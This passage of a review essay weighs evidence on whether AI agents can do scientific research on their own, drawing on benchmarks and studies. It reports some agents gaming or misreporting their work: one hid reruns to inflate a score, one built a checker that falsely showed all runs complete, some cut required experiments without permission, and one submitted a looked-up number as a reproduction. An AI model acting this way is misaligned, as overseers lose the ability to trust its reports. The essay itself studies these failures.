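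The agents also responded poorly to reviews. They had a separate copy of the model review their drafts, and in about 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. Its reviews included many of the human experts' objections, but they usually rated the papers a "weak reject" and listed serious flaws alongside minor ones. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats when they should have redesigned the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts. The same tool accepted 69.4% of ScientistTwo's papers, and its recommendations here give some reason to think that figure was generous.

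Kirgis and colleagues are rightly cautious about concluding from the AI reviews that a model can recognise bad research even when it cannot fix it. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

Human reviewers are inconsistent too. Two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Roughly half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. The reviewers in this study also knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. These are good reasons to distrust a narrow rejection, but the verdicts here were not close. More seriously, the study covered only two papers, and several members of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon automate AI research.

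A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold failed in similar ways, although that agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in about two days. It recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result, whereas the same model hid its reruns in Epoch AI's test. Honest reporting therefore seems to depend on the situation as well as the model. The difference may be that Epoch AI asked for a method that beat a particular score, which gave the agent an obvious number to inflate, while a negative result in the repeated project could still make a paper. But two studies with different scaffolds and instructions are not enough to be sure.

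An agent can also mislead people without hiding anything. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tested agents on open research problems, describes a program that Claude Fable 5 wrote to check whether it had finished its experiments. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, but Claude Fable 5 had built it from a schedule that left out four planned runs. The agent kept relying on the program in later reviews and never compared it with the original plan. The study also found that agents sometimes, without permission, ran fewer experiments than required or made an easier comparison.

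Some of these weaknesses may not last. As further evidence that agents learn poorly from failure, Kirgis and colleagues cite models that did not improve at a complex board game over 30 attempts, even when they could keep notes. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models now improve substantially over ten games. But a game gives players clear feedback on how well they did, which a failed research project often does not.

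### Better experiments than the experts

The strongest evidence in the agents' favour comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which compares models with people at choosing experiments. Its eight tasks come from AI research and include selecting training data and modelling human preferences. The model or person being tested describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent runs it and reports the result. Everyone uses the same coding agent, so programming skill gives no advantage. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor.

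Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to study the relevant literature before attempting the tasks. At least two experts attempted each task, without using AI to design or interpret experiments, and the best human attempt became the standard.

The main measure compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert's final score took the expert 40 hours and the model 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model never reaches the expert's final score, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. If the model took 40 hours to reach that score and the expert passed it after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

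Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It attempted seven of the tasks and refused one. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The method slightly favours people, because it compares the best human attempt at each task with the average of the model's six attempts.

The leading models' multipliers, which measure how much less computing they need, have doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to judge how original the solutions were. None of the 540 solutions from models contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' solutions, so 40 hours of computing may be too little for anyone to invent something on these tasks.

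People were still better at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. It also tended to test several changes in one experiment, whereas people usually tested one at a time.

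### How a good experimenter can be a poor judge

Improvement in newer models does not fully explain why these results conflict. Claude Opus 4.8, whose two papers the reviewers rejected, had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, close to that of the best experts. The tasks must therefore require different abilities.

TasteVal gives the agent a score for each solution on one dataset and bases the final score on another that the agent never sees. An agent that mistakes luck for progress wastes some computing time, but a later score may help it correct the mistake. It can do well if enough of its experiments are promising, even when it misunderstands some of the results. In the work that Kirgis and colleagues studied, no score showed the agent that a dataset was too small or that a negative result proved little. The agent had to work this out itself and then decide to start again.

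To test how much access to the scoring matters, Jaffe and Sherburn told models on four of their tasks that a hidden score existed, but not how it was calculated. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the fall is not statistically significant, and the experts had the scoring available, so we don't know how much worse they would have done without it. But we would expect a fall if models depend on outside feedback to correct their judgement.

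Claude Opus 5.5, which had one attempt at each task and no score to learn from, also met fewer than half of LabBench's criteria for choosing the next experiment. TasteVal therefore does not show that models choose experiments well in every field.

The way developers train models may explain this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a report on new tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to the article, reinforcement learning has improved models at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to use for decisions such as choosing a new research direction. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

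If this explanation is right, developers might improve agents' judgement by rewarding good scientific habits as well as correct answers, as Ríos-García and colleagues suggest. Scaffolds may also help more than their study implies. Jaffe and Sherburn tried one that made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results. The model began to predict the outcomes of experiments and list conditions for stopping them early. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high as before, although the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no improvement.

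### What outsiders can check

When an agent can't judge its own work reliably, somebody else has to, using a record of what the agent did. Ding and colleagues examined what developers had made public about 24 research systems, most of which work on AI research itself, where such records are easiest to share. Code was available for 83% of the 24 systems, but the random seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%. Only 38% had any reported method of checking whether a result was new. This last figure is less certain than the one for code, because two people classifying the same systems agreed less often on novelty checks.

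A reader who has only the code can run the system again, and may get a different result, but cannot tell how many attempts came before the one in the paper.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), by Nihar Shah and colleagues, shows why a finished paper is not enough to judge an AI system's research. The researchers tested Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist for faults that can make a result look better than it is. One is data leakage, in which a system uses test data during training. Another is running many experiments and choosing which to report after seeing the test scores.

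They also offered the systems 20 benchmark datasets to see whether the systems would pick the easiest ones, as a dishonest researcher might, or a representative set, as a careful researcher would. Agent Laboratory mostly took the ones at the top of the list, selecting the first four at a rate of 82.4% with one set of instructions and 79.6% with another.

Both systems used models that are now old, and a current model might choose benchmarks more sensibly. But a reader could not find this fault in a paper that named the benchmarks and reported the scores correctly. To find it, Shah and colleagues had to watch the systems choose and repeat the selection under controlled conditions.

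## What a benchmark score can show about a system's role

A benchmark score measures how often an AI system succeeds at tasks that somebody has assigned to it. The system's role depends on which scientific decisions people make and what would be lost if they stopped making them. People often use scores to argue about that role, but a score alone, whether low or high, can't show whether a system can only assist scientists or no longer needs them.

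### Weak systems that work alone, and strong ones that do not

The yeast laboratory at Chalmers would probably score poorly on a benchmark of biological prediction, since its hypotheses were right only about half the time. But it chose and ran its own tests within the limits people had set.

A low success rate doesn't rule out discovery if there is a reliable way to catch the failures. OpenAI's unreleased model made progress on 9% of problems, which would be a poor benchmark score, but a proof checker or a mathematician could discard the failures. Weeding out failures at the same rate would take far more time in battery research, where a single test can take months.

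If nothing catches the failures, a low score counts against a system in both roles. An agent that gets most analyses wrong, and cannot tell which ones are right, will not get from a question to a checked result on its own. It may also be a poor assistant, because a scientist who has to redo every analysis saves no work by using it.

A high score also doesn't show what role a system plays. Suppose two laboratories use an agent that scores 90% on a data-analysis benchmark. In one, a biologist reads each analysis and decides what to examine next. In the other, the agent makes those decisions and the biologist reads its final report. The agent is equally capable in both laboratories, but only in the second could it be considered close to an autonomous discoverer.

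In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) describe this difference by separating who performs an activity from who has authority over it. They add that a person's approval is a real decision only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and overrule the agent. An agent can also influence a decision it has no authority to make, by controlling which hypotheses and evidence a person sees. Unlike benchmark scores, scales of autonomy are at least intended to capture this.

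### Two benchmarks that seem to conflict

CORE-Bench Hard and ReplicationBench both test whether agents can repeat published research. Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026) say in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* that the two benchmarks give conflicting results on "the same scientific task". Bisht and colleagues conclude in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that at least one of the benchmarks must fail to measure the ability people care about.

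The best scores on CORE-Bench Hard and ReplicationBench are far apart. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version of CORE-Bench Hard. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best model averaged 22% on the benchmark it introduces.

However, the tasks differ. CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent a paper's code and data. The agent has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output. ReplicationBench, which covers 20 astrophysics papers, supplies each paper's data and its text with the answers removed, but the agent has to write the code itself. One of its easiest tasks is to count the stars near the Sun that meet four conditions. One of the hardest, which Ye and colleagues expected to take an expert several weeks, is to build a program that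 calculates gravitational forces between particles and measure its error. An agent could easily be good at running other people's code and bad at rebuilding a method from its description, so both benchmarks could be measuring what they are meant to measure.

The scores also come from different times and scaffolds. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested several models on CORE-Bench Hard at about the time Ye and colleagues tested them on ReplicationBench. The table shows three models tested on both benchmarks.

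| Model | CORE-Bench Hard | ReplicationBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.7% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.9% | 19% |
| o3 | 24.4% | 16% |

In 2025, the same models scored only 8 to 10 points higher on CORE-Bench Hard, which is hardly a contradiction. By 2026, GPT-5 had scored 84.6% on the corrected version using Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding scaffold. Some of that rise may come from the corrections. But on the same 39 tasks and at the same reasoning setting, the newer GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in CORE-Agent, the scaffold behind the 2025 results, and 94.9% in Codex CLI. Most of the apparent conflict therefore probably arises because the models had better scaffolds on one benchmark than on the other. The GPT-5.4 scores also suggest that the tiny scaffold effect Ríos-García and colleagues found does not hold in general.

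GPT-5 could do more than help a person reproduce results, so it would have been a mistake to infer such a limited role from the 26.7%. It would be a worse mistake to conclude from the 100% that agents can do research alone, because when an agent reproduces a paper, people have already chosen the question, collected the data and found the answer. *CORE-Bench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, makes the much more modest claim that reproduction is a "necessary step" towards agents that do novel research.

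### Whether a right answer means what it seems to

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bisht and colleagues cite an extreme failure, in which models got top scores on questions about chest X-rays without seeing the X-rays. The models had presumably inferred the answers from the wording of the questions.

Nadgir and colleagues found less dramatic problems in CORE-Bench Hard. Of its 45 tasks, 15 contained errors, such as a wrong reference answer, and 20 allowed shortcuts. For example, an agent could find the number it needed in an existing file instead of running the analysis. Errors lower good agents' scores while shortcuts inflate scores, so the net effect is hard to guess. Many of these problems surfaced only when agents became good enough to run into them. The best agent still got everything right after the corrections, so shortcuts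 were not the main reason for the high scores.

Contamination can also let an agent answer correctly without doing the work. Ye and colleagues tested for it by having the models guess every answer without running code. No model got more than 8.3% right, and they concluded that contamination was not a concern. That seems fair for GPT-5, which guessed about 2% of the answers correctly and scored 18% on the real test. It is less convincing for o3, which guessed about 8% correctly and scored 16%, so memory and lucky guesses could account for up to half of its score.

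An agent with internet access can look up an answer it hasn't memorized. When GPT-5.4 could not find the data for one CORE-Bench task, it searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. If it had picked the right number, it would have been credited with a successful reproduction.

Even when an agent honestly matches a published answer, that answer may be wrong. According to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), more than half of computational results in some fields fail to reproduce, even with the original code and data. CORE-Bench mostly avoids papers with such results because its builders chose projects from Code Ocean, a site that hosts research code other people can run. This makes the grading more reliable but excludes cases where independent judgement matters a great deal. On most of these benchmarks, an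 agent would lose marks for showing that a published result is wrong, even though a scientist who did so would be making a contribution. REPRO-BENCH, a social science benchmark, is an exception because it includes papers that reproduce poorly, and the agent has to judge how reproducible each one is.

### Averages and consistency

An average score also doesn't show how dependable a system is. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 22% on ReplicationBench, but scored 39% when Ye and colleagues counted only its best attempts. The higher figure is more relevant if somebody can recognise the good attempt; otherwise, the average is.

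Small failure rates add up over a whole inquiry. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting each of eight stages right and never corrects an earlier mistake. It will get all eight right only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). An agent that scores 90% on a benchmark for each stage could therefore get most complete studies wrong. A person who corrected half of the mistakes at each stage would raise the chance of success to 95% per stage and 66% for the whole study.

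Agents would be more useful if they could flag the results that people need to check. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents repeatedly on the corrected CORE-Bench tasks and recorded the confidence each one reported. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%. More seriously, their confidence was no better than random guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. A scientist who relied on it to decide what to check would have checked many correct results and been no more likely to find the errors than by checking at random.

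### Real requests

Most of these tests also lack ecological validity, meaning their tasks do not closely resemble real work. Benchmark tasks usually come with exact instructions, while scientists often do not say exactly what they want, and they change their minds as results come in.

*K-Bench* comes closer by using 178 requests that people actually sent to K-Dense Web, a commercial research agent, along with any files they attached. The language models that judged the results could open the files each run produced. On average, they gave 7.33 out of 10 for communication but 6.22 for scientific accuracy. They reported overclaiming, the most common fault, in 31.4% of their assessments. Of all the marks, 47.6% fell below 8, the level at which a specialist would accept the work with minor edits.

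This realism limits what the marks can show. The requests have no reference answers and no scientists attempted them, so the marks reflect language models' judgments of the work. K-Bench also uses only the first message of each conversation, whereas in real use a scientist could object to an overclaimed result in the next message. The test therefore shows how much correction the models might need, but not how well they would respond to it. The researchers work for the company that runs K-Dense Web, and they tested the models without its databases and special tools. They have some interest in showing that a model alone is not enough.

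### System alone, person alone, and both

A more direct way to measure a system's role is to give the same tasks to the system alone, a person alone, and the two together. Suppose the system succeeds at 40% of the tasks, the person at 50%, and the pair at 70%. The system adds 20 percentage points to the person's score, and the person adds 30 to the system's. We would expect both contributions to be large if the system is a useful assistant but not yet a replacement.

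Suppose a better model scores 69% alone, while the pair still scores 70%. The person then adds almost nothing on these tasks. If the model scored 75% alone, the person would be lowering the score, perhaps by overruling correct answers. If a benchmark reported only the pair's score, readers could not tell these cases apart. The model's score alone would not show whether a person could improve on it.

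Even in the original example, the pair could reach 70% without working together, as long as somebody could pick out the right answer afterwards. If the system and the person fail independently, both fail at 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, of the tasks, so at least one succeeds at the other 70%. Picking out the right answer is realistic in mathematics, where a proof checker can do it. In biology, getting the full 70% would take very good judgement about which answer to trust.

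The pair also has more resources than either one alone. Zheng and colleagues point to research on teams of AI agents that separates the benefit of collaborating from the benefit of extra resources. A study with people could try to do the same by adding one group in which two scientists work together and another in which the system gets more computing time.

A test that removes people should also separate the loss of their labour from the loss of their judgement. If we removed everyone from the Chalmers laboratory, it would stop because nobody would prepare the solutions, which wouldn't show who does the science. A better test would keep the technicians and remove only people's scientific decisions, ideally one at a time. If results got much worse when people stopped choosing between hypotheses, but stayed the same when they stopped approving the analysis code, we would know which of those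 decisions still mattered.

### The nearest real evidence

Nadgir and colleagues ran an experiment with two of the three groups. Five people with master's degrees in data science tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. A random draw decided whether they worked alone or with GPT-5.4. Sessions without GPT-5.4 lasted about 2.1 times as long as sessions with it. Five of the 25 sessions without it reached the three-hour limit, compared with none of the 25 sessions with it.

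In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, a person started it and it did the rest of the work. People were therefore nearly unnecessary in most sessions, even though the study was about collaboration. They mattered in the other six, once because the agent had made major errors. The study measured time and did not check whether the reproductions were correct, so people might have caught mistakes that nobody counted. The five participants were also among the study's authors.

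The best-known evidence on whole research projects comes from a conference that required AI systems to be the main authors. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*) asked all submitters how much of each stage the AI had done. Papers in which the AI did at least 95% of every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. Bisht and colleagues describe this as a controlled study in which quality fell under full automation.

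Authors decided for themselves how much to leave to the AI and then estimated the share, so this was not a controlled study. Those who left everything to the AI may also have put less effort into choosing a topic or discarding weak papers. The percentages imply that about 7 fully automated papers were accepted, a rate of roughly 12%, compared with about 21% for the rest. With numbers this small, the gap could be chance. Papers in which the AI did more than half of every stage made up almost the same share of submissions (56.7%) as of accepted papers (55.3%). The results are a reason to run a controlled experiment, but they are weak evidence that people improve the research.

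PersonaScienceBench replaces the human collaborator with a language model, which makes it easy to change the collaborator and keep the task the same. Wu and colleagues gave the simulated researcher four different personalities, including an agronomist who prefers familiar methods and an electrical engineer who likes speed and novelty. GPT-6 Astra's average score changed little, from 44.9 without the personalities to 46.2 with them, while GPT-5.5's fell from 43.5 to 37.6.

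The benchmark also measures whether agents ask for what they need. In tasks where the simulated researcher held back necessary facts, Claude Opus 5.5 obtained 99% of them and Gemini 3.7 Flash 75%, although their overall scores were almost equal (49.5 and 48.2).

Wu and colleagues did not test the agent or the simulated researcher alone. Such tests would not fully solve the problem, because the benchmark's builders chose to give some facts only to the researcher. An agent without a partner would do worse mainly because it lacked those facts, so the drop in its score would show how much the facts helped, but not whether a scientist's judgement improves the work.

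### Testing the choice of questions

All of these comparisons start with a task that somebody has chosen. They cannot show whether a system could choose good questions.

Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn asked 110 research group leaders to rate how interesting they found 4,400 ideas from a language-model system, and nearly a quarter of the ideas got 4 or 5 out of 5. Other researchers test whether a program can predict which topics scientists will connect in future papers. Khosrowi argues in *Automating Pursuitworthiness* that predictive accuracy is a poor measure of whether a system can guide research.

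His main reason is that such predictions can be self-fulfilling. If a bank's customers hear a forecast that it will run out of money, they may withdraw their savings and cause the shortage. Similarly, if scientists and funders follow a system's predictions about promising topics, papers on those topics will appear whether or not the topics were promising. Tests on past papers avoid this problem because the predictions could not have influenced anyone. But these tests mostly show that the system can predict what scientists would have done anyway.

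Khosrowi distinguishes five effects a recommendation could have. It could speed up research that would have happened anyway, lead scientists to good questions they would have missed, or steer them away from bad ones. It could also draw them into worthless projects or away from valuable ones. To tell these apart, we need to know what the scientists would have done without the system.

A funder could test this by randomly assigning research groups to choose their own questions, take questions from a system, or choose after seeing the system's suggestions. Specialists who did not know where the questions came from could judge the results several years later. This would apply the three-way comparison to questions instead of answers. The experiment would be slow and expensive, and groups would influence one another by reading each other's papers, but it would provide much better evidence than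 ratings of ideas that nobody has tried.

The specialists would still need a standard for what was worth doing. Citations are a flawed standard because they depend partly on funding, fashion and who knows whom. Khosrowi points out that an idea isn't good just because scientists are likely to pursue it, or just because they would otherwise ignore it. People could instead state their values in advance and let the system choose questions that serve those values. But scientists often work out their goals as a project develops, so people might have to keep making decisions throughout, as Tan recommends.

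Khosrowi also describes a view on which a discovery is significant only because people played the right part in deciding that it is. If that view is correct, no experiment could show that a system had taken over deciding what matters, although an experiment could still show that scientists were glad they had followed the system's suggestions.
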